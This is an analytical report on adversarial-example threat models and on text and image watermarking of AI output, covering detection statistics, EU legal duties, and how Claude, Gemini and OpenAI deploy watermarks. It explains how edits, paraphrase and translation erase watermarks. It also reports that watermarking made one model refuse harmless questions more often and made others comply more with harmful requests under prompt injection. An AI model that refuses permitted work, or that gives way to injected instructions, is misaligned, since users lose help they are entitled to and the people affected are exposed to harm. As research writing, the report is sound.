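Their main example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises copyrighted video. The pirate must keep the match watchable but has no reason to hide the changes, since the viewers know the stream is pirated. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. Both changes are very large in L2 and L∞ distance, so a recogniser that is perfectly robust to L∞ changes of up to 8/255 could still miss the stream.

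Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit. In the strictest case, which most defence papers assume, the attacker is given a particular image and must make changes that nobody could notice. A pirate only has to preserve the content of the copied work. Someone in disguise at a face scanner can present any face, as long as it doesn't look suspicious. Other attackers just have to include some payload, such as working malware, or have no restrictions at all. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies one of these cases for security reasons to give at least one convincing example. They had trouble finding a good one for attacks that only have to look unsuspicious. Their example of a hidden command to a voice assistant is convincing only if a person is listening and the device doesn't answer aloud.

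Papernot and colleagues had given a partial reply in 2015, when they set aside inputs far from the training data as irrelevant to security because people, at least, can easily detect them. That is reasonable for a road sign that passengers can see, but it fails for the boxing match, where the people watching want the attack to succeed, and for any system that nobody watches.

Testing defences against small changes is still useful for security because real attackers can make small changes too. A pirate trying to evade a video recogniser may crop the video but may also adjust its pixels invisibly, so a recogniser that fails against invisible changes also fails against the pirate, provided the pirate knows enough about the system to compute them. A numerical limit on distortion also makes a defence's claim possible to refute. Athalye and colleagues recommend claims of the form "90% accuracy"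 under a stated distortion with full white-box access, and they could hardly have shown that seven defences fell short of their claims without such numbers. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly and left the search for a better one to others. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are good reasons other than security to study small perturbations.

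These replies justify running the tests, but not calling a model secure because it passed one. If small changes break a defence, that is strong evidence against it wherever attackers control the exact pixels, but surviving them is only weak evidence of safety because most attackers have other options. All 186 scores in Bunzel's comparison refer to L∞ or L2 budgets, so a company that screens for pirated boxing matches couldn't learn from them what happens when someone crops the picture.

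## How well does a watermark measured in the laboratory survive in use?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a language model's output so that a detector with a secret key can recognise it. The pattern is in the model's choice of words, so the text reads normally and contains no hidden characters.

Laboratory tests often run the detector on unedited model output. In use, people correct, shorten, paraphrase and translate text before anyone checks it, and some do so to remove the watermark. How much of the watermark survives depends on the scheme and on how much the wording could have varied when the model generated the text.

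### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known scheme. To choose each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, turns the logits into probabilities, and samples from them. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) describes how the scheme changes this process. For each new token, a pseudorandom function of the previous h tokens splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The model adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual. Because the split depends on the preceding tokens, the same token can be green in one place and red in another.

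A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of getting a green token by e², or about 7.4. If the green tokens together had a 25% chance, the bonus raises it to 71%. But if a red token had a 99.9% chance, the bonus raises the chance of a green one only from 0.1% to 0.7%.

The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists, counts the green tokens G among all T tokens, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

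The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the average for unmarked text. With γ = 0.25, a passage of 200 unmarked tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A passage with 80 has a z-score of 4.9, and less than one in 100,000 unmarked passages would score that high by chance.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed, changes how the model draws from its probabilities without changing the probabilities themselves. Google has used it in its Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic has based the watermark in its newer Claude models on SynthID-Text.

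In the simplest version, the model draws two candidate tokens, possibly identical, from its ordinary probabilities. A function assigns each candidate a g-value of 0 or 1 based on the key, the preceding tokens (usually four) and the candidate itself. The model outputs the candidate with the higher g-value, choosing at random if they tie. The full method draws more candidates and runs a knockout tournament, with new g-values in each round. To detect the mark, the operator recomputes a text's g-values and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

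The size of the excess depends on how much choice the model had. Let C be the chance that two draws give the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. If the candidates are identical, the winner has a g-value of 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has a g-value of 1 unless both candidates have 0, so the chance is three quarters. Together,

P(g = 1) = C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4.

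Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, take this formula from the published analysis of SynthID-Text and call the excess, (1 − C)/4, the signal ε. The signal is 0.125 when two words are equally likely and only 0.005 when one of them has a probability of 99%. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so text made up of such near-certain tokens has to be about 640 times as long to give the same confidence. Computer code and short factual answers consist largely of near-certain tokens. The formula describes only the first round of the tournament, but later rounds can't make up for the lack of likely alternatives.

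SynthID-Text has a "non-distortionary" setting, which the simple version above illustrates. Across all possible keys, each of the two candidates wins equally often, so every token appears as often as it would without a watermark. This guarantee covers only a single response, averaged over keys. A particular response may still change, and a model with one fixed key may behave differently than it did before.

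*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports an evaluation of SynthID-Text that included a comparison of nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. Users' feedback showed no statistically significant loss of quality. Such evidence from deployment is rare in this field, but the live comparison measured only quality, so it could not show how many watermarked passages the detector would still recognise after users had edited them. The paper acknowledges that editing and paraphrasing weaken detection. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) promised a watermark "without impacting the quality, accuracy, creativity or speed" of generation, and added that SynthID was not a "silver bullet" for identifying AI-generated content.

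### Detection on two open models

Nobody outside Google or Anthropic can turn off the watermark in those companies' products and compare the results. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) therefore tested the public SynthID-Text code, in its non-distortionary setting, on the open-weight models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts with the watermark, without it but from the same random seed, and without it from a different seed. The run with the different seed showed how much a model's answers vary even without a watermark. The team repeated this for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, and set the limits for equivalence beforehand. For prose, perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts the text) could change by at most 5%, and a model acting as judge had to prefer the watermarked answer between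 45% and 55% of the time. For code, the share of programs that passed their tests could change by at most five percentage points.

| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Judge's preference for watermarked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs that pass, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
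| Programs that pass, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC on full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC on full-length code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

(The detection rates are at a false-positive rate of 1%.)

On prose, the watermark made no more difference than a new seed did. Watermarked and unwatermarked responses were also as similar in meaning as two unwatermarked responses were. On code, Gemma lost nothing and Llama lost 3.1 points. Nemecek and colleagues describe this as an effect of "at most" three points, which is slightly too strong because three points is the best estimate. The confidence interval extends just past the five-point limit, so Llama did not meet their criterion for equivalence.

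Detection was much less reliable. At 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, the detector missed 60% of watermarked passages, even though they were unedited and it had the right key. On code it did little better than chance, because code is predictable and the programs were short. Fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell them apart. These results suggest that watermarking code is a larger problem for anyone trying to detect the watermark than for users, many of whom had complained that it would spoil generated code.

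A better detector might improve these figures. Nemecek and colleagues scored each text by its plain average g-value, but Google's public code also includes a trained detector. The researchers set the thresholds on the same unmarked outputs that they used in the test. This gave the detector only a small advantage over real use, since a watermark's operator can generate as much unmarked text as it needs to set thresholds.

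The prose results also show that detection improves less with passage length than the simplest theory predicts. If every token gave independent evidence of the same average strength, a detector that catches 39% of passages at 200 tokens should catch about 72% at 400. The measured rates were 56% and 59%. One likely reason is that some passages are predictable throughout, so doubling their length adds little evidence.

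All of this evidence is about the watermarking method itself. A company may run the watermark at a different strength or switch it off for very predictable tokens, and neither Google nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does. Even a small difference in the code can matter. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) examined a published test for detecting, without the key, whether a model has a watermark. The tester prompts the model to copy a string of digits and then choose one of four words, and checks whether the choices shift with the digits as they would under a keyed watermark. On a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, the test detected standard SynthID-Text and found nothing when the watermark was off.

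SynthID-Text skips the watermark whenever the same few preceding tokens have already occurred. The standard code starts with an empty record of past tokens. Desyatirikov made a version whose record also includes the prompt. The watermark still worked, but the test no longer detected it, because digits the model copied from the prompt counted as a repeat at the position being tested. The test also found nothing in ten configurations on a Claude model that Anthropic says has a watermark, though outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was the same. A researcher who had validated the test only on the standard code might have concluded that Claude's text was unmarked.

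### What edits do to the signal

Delbianco and colleagues calculate how quickly edits erase a watermark of this kind. Suppose that each token's g-value is 1 with probability 1/2 in unmarked text and 1/2 + ε in marked text, and that someone then replaces each token with probability δ. A g-value depends on its own token and on the h tokens before it. It keeps its bias only if the editor leaves all h + 1 of them alone, which happens with probability

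ρ = (1 − δ)^(h+1).

The average g-value of the edited text is therefore 1/2 + ερ instead of 1/2 + ε.

The effect on the detector is larger than this suggests. The average of n g-values varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), so the edited text stands out from unmarked text by

ερ ÷ 1/(2√n) = 2ερ√n

standard deviations. If ρ halves, √n has to double to compensate, which means four times as much text. In general, the text needed grows as 1/ρ².

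SynthID-Text usually has h = 4. Replacing 10% of the tokens then gives ρ = 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and detection takes about 2.9 times as much text. Replacing 20% gives ρ = 0.33, and detection takes about 9.3 times as much. One of the team's simulations had a signal of 0.095. With that signal, catching 95% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate takes about 440 tokens if the text is unedited, about 1,250 after 10% replacement and about 4,100 after 20%.

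A real detector has to include the g-values that edits have spoiled, which add noise and no signal. If a fraction ρ of the g-values keep their full signal, the detector therefore needs more than 1/ρ times the text, or more than 3.1 times for 20% replacement. A factor of 1/ρ would be enough for a detector that could identify and ignore the spoiled values, but that is another oracle condition. In the simulation, the 1/ρ rule implied that a text with 4,000 scored tokens could tolerate 36% replacement, but the detector tolerated about 20%.

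Combining the formula with the measurements by Nemecek and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how well their detector would do on edited prose. The next table assumes h = 4 and average g-values that are normally distributed, with the same spread for marked and unmarked text. The first row is measured and the others are calculated.

| Tokens replaced | Text needed, relative to unedited | Detected at 200 tokens | Detected at 400 tokens |
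|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 39% | 56–59% |
| 5% | 1.7 times | about 23% | about 34–36% |
| 10% | 2.9 times | about 13% | about 19–21% |
| 20% | 9.3 times | about 5% | about 6–7% |

The detection rate can't fall below 1%, because the detector flags that share of unmarked text. These estimates may be somewhat too low, because passages in which the model had a lot of choice start with a stronger mark, which would survive more editing than the average suggests. Still, the EU's code of practice asks its signatories to mark text longer than 200 tokens, and on these figures, replacing one token in ten would make the detector miss most passages of that length.

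The derivation assumes that the editor replaces each token independently, doesn't know the key, and doesn't change the text's length or how it divides into tokens. It also assumes that a g-value loses its whole signal if the editor changes its token or any part of its context. Delbianco and colleagues confirmed the formula in a simulation with a single tournament round and artificial word probabilities. The simulation satisfies these assumptions by design, so it checks the algebra but not whether real editors behave this way.

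People tend to rewrite one sentence and leave the next alone, and clustered edits do less harm to a watermark than scattered ones. If someone replaces a continuous block making up 10% of a long text, nearly 90% of the g-values keep their signal, and the detector needs only about 1.2 times as much text as before. The formula does not cover insertions, deletions, paraphrase or translation, and the last two can change nearly every token. In their review of earlier experiments, Nemecek and colleagues conclude that watermarks largely survive light edits, are substantially weakened when a second model paraphrases the text, and do not survive translation. Someone who drafts in English and publishes in Spanish may therefore remove the watermark without knowing it was there.

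A developer could also make the watermark more robust to editing by choosing a smaller h, so that each edit spoils fewer g-values. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tests three text watermarks, including Unigram, which uses the same green list whatever the preceding tokens. That amounts to h = 0, and under the formula, replacing 20% of the tokens then increases the text needed by a factor of only 1.6. But a fixed list is easier for an attacker to work out from samples, so the developer gives up some protection against people who study the watermark.

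A detector can also fail when its operator sets the threshold using unedited text. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a test designed to miss only 10% of watermarked documents. When they replaced 15% of the tokens without changing the threshold, the test missed between 80% and 99.8% of the documents. The operator's 10% figure would be correct for unedited documents, but not for the edited ones that people later submit.

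A person may also write a text and have a model correct it. Anthropic notes that Claude's watermark covers only the words Claude chooses, so if Claude makes only a few corrections, the watermark may be too weak to detect. After heavier editing, the detector may flag a text even though a person supplied the ideas and wrote most of the sentences. Such mixed texts are probably very common, but Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for them.

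### Can any watermark resist removal?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand every attacker without spoiling the text. Their attacker doesn't have the key and doesn't need to know which scheme the developer used. The attacker uses a quality oracle, which can tell whether a text is still a good response to the original prompt, and a perturbation oracle, which makes small random rewrites with a reasonable chance of preserving the text's quality.

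The attacker starts from the marked text and asks for a rewrite, keeping the new version if the quality oracle accepts it and otherwise returning to the previous one. The proof assumes that these rewrites can lead from any good response to any other, and that they mix quickly. After enough rounds, the text is then practically a random choice among good responses and no longer depends on the starting text. Since the mark was in that starting text, the detector will flag the result about as rarely as it flags unmarked text.

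This result is strong because it covers schemes that nobody has invented yet. But it too depends on oracles, which here help the attacker. A real attacker has to use another model as the judge, and that model will sometimes accept a version that has lost an important fact. The attacker also needs a tool that rewrites well and the patience to run it many times. Zhang and colleagues answer that weaker models can do both the judging and the rewriting, because judging a response is easier than writing one. That seems plausible for an essay or a product review, but in a long technical report a weak judge could easily miss a changed number.

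The theorem rules out a guarantee against all attackers who have these tools. Delbianco and colleagues stress that it doesn't make every deployed watermark useless, and Nemecek and colleagues read it as a limit on claims of permanence, not as proof that removal is easy. A watermark's usefulness depends largely on what the operator wants it for. A developer that wants to keep its own model's output out of future training data mostly faces people who have no reason to remove the mark. Organised disinformation is harder for a platform to catch this way, because the people behind it have a reason to remove the mark and may prefer an unmarked open-weight model.

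Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues set a different kind of limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). It involves no attacker. Let D be the total variation distance between machine text and human text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. For every detector,

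AUROC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2.

A detector flags some set of texts, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most D. The best possible curve of true positives against false positives therefore starts at D, rises parallel to the diagonal until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under that curve is the right-hand side of the formula. No detector can have an AUROC above 0.595 if D is 0.1, or above 0.875 if D is 0.5.

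The bound increasingly limits tools that look for a machine-like style, because models keep getting better at writing like people. It restricts watermarks less. To someone with the key, the distance D between marked and human text can be large even if the two read exactly the same. D grows with the length of the passage and shrinks with editing. The formula doesn't give a value for D, so its practical use is as a reason to ask which texts and edits a developer tested.

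### Image watermarks

Watermarks in images have also done poorly against people who try to remove them. Erasing the Invisible, a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, asked teams to remove invisible watermarks from images, with knowledge of the method in one track and without it in the other. The winners, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, reported in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) that they had removed 95.7% of the marks with negligible loss of image quality by rebuilding the pictures with image-generating models. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) describes an attack that requires neither access to the detector nor knowledge of the scheme. Among watermarks that alter an image's structure, the attack lowered the best detection rate to 43%. These figures cover only the schemes that the researchers could test. Google had by then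 marked more than ten billion images and video frames, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), but it offered the matching verification service only to trusted testers, so the broader research community could not measure that detector in the same way.

### Does a watermark change how a model behaves?

Watermarks may also affect the model itself. *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026), a September 2026 article on the news site TechRadar, reported that researchers had found a way watermarks could make language models less secure. The article covered *The Provenance Tax*, a post that Lasso Security, a company selling AI security products, had published on its website the day before.

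Lasso Security ran open models with and without SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary setting and found that the watermark changed whether models refused harmful requests, whether they kept refusing under prompt injection, and which tools they called as agents. The size of the effect depended on the model and the key. Lasso compared how well the two versions did overall and also counted how often they disagreed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average score.

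Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, reports that the company tested both versions on a standard benchmark of tool calls, with the same inputs and random seed, and that six of the seven models scored lower with the watermark. Blanco (2026), in *Watermarking IA*, reports that for Gemma-3-27b the rate of disagreement on harmful requests rose from 6.0% to 23.5% under prompt injection, with a net increase in compliance of up to 12.5 percentage points. These figures come from press accounts of a company blog and need some caution, particularly because Lasso's own summary refers to six models rather than seven.

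A model that samples at random will sometimes refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, with or without a watermark, so disagreement alone is not evidence of harm. Rerunning the model with a new seed gives a baseline for this variation, as in the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues. Lasso reports that on some models the watermark caused more disagreement than a change of temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. That is informative, but a temperature change is a less direct comparison than a new seed. The net change in compliance is more worrying, since random variation should push about as many answers one way as the other.

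A net change is compatible with the guarantee that the watermark doesn't distort the model's probabilities, because the guarantee averages over keys, and a product might use a single key for a long time. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin its reply with a word that leads to refusal or with one that leads to compliance. If the key gives the refusal word a g-value of 1 and the compliance word a 0, one tournament round produces the refusal word unless both draws are the compliance word, so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. The chance falls to 25% with the opposite g-values and stays at 50% with equal ones. The average over keys is still 50%, but if the product uses a single key, all its users get the chance set by that key.

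This could affect many requests at once. The g-values depend on the preceding tokens, but the standard code does not take these from the prompt when generation starts. A given key may therefore bias the first word of every reply in the same way, and the opening of a reply often determines whether the model refuses. Lasso's finding that the effect varies with the key is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

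Verma and colleagues had found similar effects with other watermarks more than a year earlier. They tested the green-list scheme and the Gumbel watermark, a distortion-free scheme that uses the key to fix the random numbers that select each token, on instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Truthfulness fell under both schemes in every model in their main comparison, but the effect on safety differed between models. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers only because it became more cautious about everything. Its refusals of harmless questions rose by 14.2% with the green list and by 43.5% with Gumbel, so a team that measured only unsafe answers would have concluded that the watermark made the model safer. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless questions and gave more unsafe answers, by 1.2% and 3.9%.

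The favourable quality results from Nemecek and colleagues don't conflict with this. They tested general prose and code, and dropped every prompt that at least one version of the model refused. On one model, they dropped only four of the 500 prose prompts because of refusals or empty responses, so the quality results are sound, but the experiment could not have detected a change in refusals.

Verma and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model writes two to four watermarked answers and a separate reward model, trained to score answers for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, picks the best. This largely restored truthfulness, safety and helpfulness without weakening detection. However, the model has to generate two to four times as much text, and a chatbot could not show an answer until all the candidates were finished. For the Gumbel scheme, which otherwise gives the same answer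 every time from a fixed seed, the team also had to add some randomness and give up the guarantee of no distortion. The benefits and drawbacks are known for the two schemes they tested, but an operator of SynthID-Text would still need to try the remedy with its own model and key. According to Blanco, Lasso advises developers to repeat their safety tests with the exact watermark settings they plan to use.

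## How did watermarking become a legal duty, and what does compliance show?

On 2 August 2026, the European Union began to require companies that offer generative AI there to mark the output so that software can recognise it. The duty covers text, although text watermarks often disappear when people edit the text. The move from voluntary pledges to this law took about three years, and companies and regulators often promised more than anyone had shown was possible.

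### From a pledge to a law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. The announcement mentioned mechanisms such as watermarks that would tell users when content is AI-generated, but the commitments themselves applied this only to audio and visual content, so no company had promised to watermark text. The day before the announcement, OpenAI had withdrawn a tool for recognising AI-written text, which Nemecek and colleagues attribute to its low accuracy. The tool analysed writing style rather than checking for a watermark, so its failure was not evidence against watermarks.

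The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, covers text. Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. At the time, nobody had shown that a text watermark could meet all four requirements, and Google's large evaluation of SynthID-Text appeared only four months later. The feasibility condition allows for this, but it leaves open how well a watermark has to work. A provider whose watermark disappears in translation, for example, can argue that nothing better is feasible.

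In August 2024, after a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI confirmed that it had built a text watermark but not released it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the detector worked well after minor changes such as paraphrasing, but poorly when someone translated the text, had another model rewrite it or manipulated special characters, which made the watermark "trivial" to bypass. OpenAI also worried that large-scale use would lead to false accusations. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that checked 50,000 essays written without AI would flag about 500.

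OpenAI was also concerned about people who write in a second language and use ChatGPT to improve their English. If a student wrote an essay and had ChatGPT rework the clumsy sentences, a detector could correctly find a watermark in the result. This differs from the better-known problem of style-based detectors wrongly flagging non-native writers. Nemecek and colleagues point out that this earlier finding does not transfer directly to watermarks, because a watermark detector checks for a key and ignores style.

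OpenAI published no error rates with these reasons, so outsiders could not judge how serious the problems were. Still, two years before the duty applied, the company had explained why it considered its text watermark unready.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, fills in the details of the law. Six independent experts drafted the code over three rounds of consultation. About 190 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

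Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than some summaries suggest. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, states that following the Code "will create a presumption of compliance", while the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Both can be true, because an authority can rebut a presumption. In practice, authorities may mostly check adherence, because the European Commission expects enforcement to focus on it.

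The Code requires signatories to mark images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, which should remain if someone strips the metadata. It requires both because the drafters believe no single marking technique meets all four legal requirements, a view they had held since their first version, as Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reported. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply pasted into an email, cannot carry metadata, so the Code allows a watermark alone.

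This exception is based on what plain text can carry, not on evidence that watermarks are more dependable in text. Under the Code, a company's marking techniques are also judged together, so one can make up for another's weaknesses, but when text has only a watermark, there is no other technique to make up for the watermark's weaknesses.

A company could add a second layer by logging its output and comparing suspicious texts with the log. The Code makes logging optional, limits how long companies may keep the data, and does not accept logging as a substitute for marking. The choice is defensible because compulsory logging would mean keeping records of what chatbots write for millions of people. But it was based on privacy and cost and doesn't show that one layer is enough.

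Very short text is exempt, but signatories must apply a watermark to text above 200 tokens, "even though it may have lower reliability" than in very long text. They may restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until better detectors exist. This reduces the harm from wrong results, because fewer untrained people will act on them, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate. It also fits poorly with the Code's own definition of effective marking, which requires that people can access and understand the detection results, because most people currently can't do so for chatbot text.

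The required tests are sensible. A company must measure detection errors on unaltered content of varied length and subject. It must repeat these measurements after ordinary changes, including word substitution, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. It must also assess attacks meant to remove or misuse the mark. Many laboratory studies have omitted these conditions. But the Code sets no maximum error rate, and each company chooses which attacks are plausible enough to test. A company could presumably find that its text watermark does not survive translation and still comply, as long as nothing better was technically feasible.

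Companies must run these tests before release and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real-world use. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they may use internal ones. Authorities can ask for the documentation, and companies may invite outside experts. But these provisions do not require companies to publish their results or let outsiders repeat the tests. Each company therefore chooses the texts, edits, attacks and detection threshold. Many defences against adversarial examples looked strong when their own designers chose the tests, and outsiders could at least re-run the code for those.

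The duty applied from 2 August to new systems and from 2 December to those already on the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Common technical standards and detailed rules for interoperable detection were still unfinished on 2 December, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*). Poland's enforcement office, the first national one in the EU to be fully set up, had been operating for only five weeks, so authorities are unlikely to have reviewed many internal tests by then.

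### Claude's watermark and its reception

Anthropic disclosed its watermarking plans on 10 August by updating a help page, PPC Land reported. Four days later, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explained them more fully. New Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text wherever Claude is offered, because Anthropic had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Users could not turn the watermark off.

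Anthropic said the watermark has no practical effect on quality, inserts no hidden characters, uses no extra tokens and carries nothing that identifies a user. To support the quality claim, it cited Google's evaluation of SynthID-Text and internal tests whose data it did not publish. Google tested the method on its own models and settings, so its results are only indirect evidence about Claude.

The explanation covered most of the limits, including that the mark is weak in short passages, factual statements, code and lightly proofread text. Text without the mark wasn't necessarily written by a person, since another company's model may have produced it. If the mark is detected, Claude was probably involved, but perhaps only as an editor.

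Anthropic was less clear about editing. It wrote that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that replacing every word will. Replacing one token in ten may be enough to make the public SynthID-Text detector miss most 200-token passages, yet a reader could conclude from Anthropic's wording that the mark stays detectable until nearly every word has changed. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now gives a better description, warning that heavy editing, paraphrase, translation or mixing with other writing can leave no detectable mark.

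Many users reacted angrily. Thousands of people joined online discussions within days, and some cancelled their subscriptions. The most prominent objection was that a watermark would inevitably damage code. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications staff who use Claude to clean up or translate a press release could add an AI watermark to a draft written by a person. This is true of translations, because Claude chooses every word, but unlikely for light proofreading.

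A GitHub tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 stars, which work like public bookmarks, within a week. Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked, and its developer had no direct way to test it against Claude's watermark because Anthropic had not yet given outsiders a detector. The developer's claim had even less evidence behind it than Anthropic's.

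Anthropic had promised a detector "soon", and opened one to regulators, media organisations and researchers at the start of September, according to Renascence's *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (2026). In early December the detector was still in private preview, and only eligible organisations and selected business customers could request access. Anthropic has kept its promise in a restricted form, which the Code allows. Neither its explanation nor its help page gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

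By the December deadline, Anthropic had also extended the watermark to many older models. For six of them, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the default sampling settings, such as temperature. Developers often change these settings, so some of the text from these models is probably unmarked.

### What OpenAI and Google have done

OpenAI endorsed the Code the day after its publication in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), which cited the company's years of work on the origin of AI-generated content. That work had produced marks for images and later audio, but none for text. Around the end of July, OpenAI was still "working to expand" its measures to text, and in August one of its help pages described text support only as a goal.

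On 5 October, OpenAI introduced a text watermark called textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". OpenAI applies it by default only for eligible users in the EU of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Business customers using its API can opt in anywhere. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that a newsroom might qualify.

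OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has published detection rates. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, with a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. OpenAI also said that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it had tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison.

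Given these numbers, the 2024 statement that the earlier detector worked well on paraphrased text looks optimistic, though the two systems may differ. Most of OpenAI's objections from 2024 still apply, and the main change since then is that the law now requires a mark. OpenAI has reduced the risk of false accusations by restricting the detector, but anyone can still remove the mark by rewriting the text.

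Google has watermarked text in its Gemini app since May 2024, but the public still can't check text for the watermark. Opace, a digital agency, reviewed Google's pages on 30 October 2026 and found that the public verification tool accepted images, video and audio but not text. Google also offers a detector that developers can use with their own watermarked models. It returns "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and the operator sets the thresholds between them. Including "uncertain" seems wise because the method often lacks enough evidence either way. However, outsiders can't use this detector on Gemini's text because they don't have Gemini's secret key.

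For now, each company's detector recognises only that company's mark. A newspaper checking a suspicious article would need access to at least three detectors, and three negative results would not rule out that an unmarked open-weight model wrote it. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They could agree on a standard way to send queries, share a detector, or add a public signal to the content showing which detector to use.

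### Who could check the claims?

Nemecek and colleagues sorted the claims of users and companies by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can test some with public tools. Settling others requires the vendor's help, such as matched outputs from one model with the watermark on and off. A few can't be settled without institutions that do not exist yet, such as an independent auditor with access to the keys. The table applies this sorting to Claude and adds what has happened since the detector opened.

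| Question about Claude's watermark | What would settle it | Who could supply it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it add hidden characters or tokens? | Inspecting the text and token counts | Anyone | Outside inspection supports Anthropic |
| Does it reduce quality? | Matched outputs with and without the mark | Anthropic | Evidence only from other models |
| Does it survive light editing? | Edited text run through the real detector | Approved users of the detector | Anthropic gives no detection rates |
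| How often does it flag human text that Claude edited? | The same detector, run on mixed text | Approved users of the detector | Rate unknown |
| Could it identify a customer? | An audit of how Anthropic assigns keys | An independent auditor | No accredited auditor |

The sorting also separates evidence about a watermarking method from evidence about a particular deployment. The two were mixed up in much of the August argument. Users applied results from cruder watermarks to Claude, while Anthropic relied partly on results from Gemini.

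Outsiders could test only one of Anthropic's assurances on Claude itself, the one about hidden characters and extra tokens, and it held up. This is a modest reason to trust the others, though a false statement about this one would have been the easiest to expose.

Nemecek and colleagues want detectors to report a score, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close a text came to the threshold. A score would be better, but approved researchers could still learn a lot from yes-or-no answers by editing several hundred watermarked passages and counting how many the detector still flags. This would also show whether the removal tools work.

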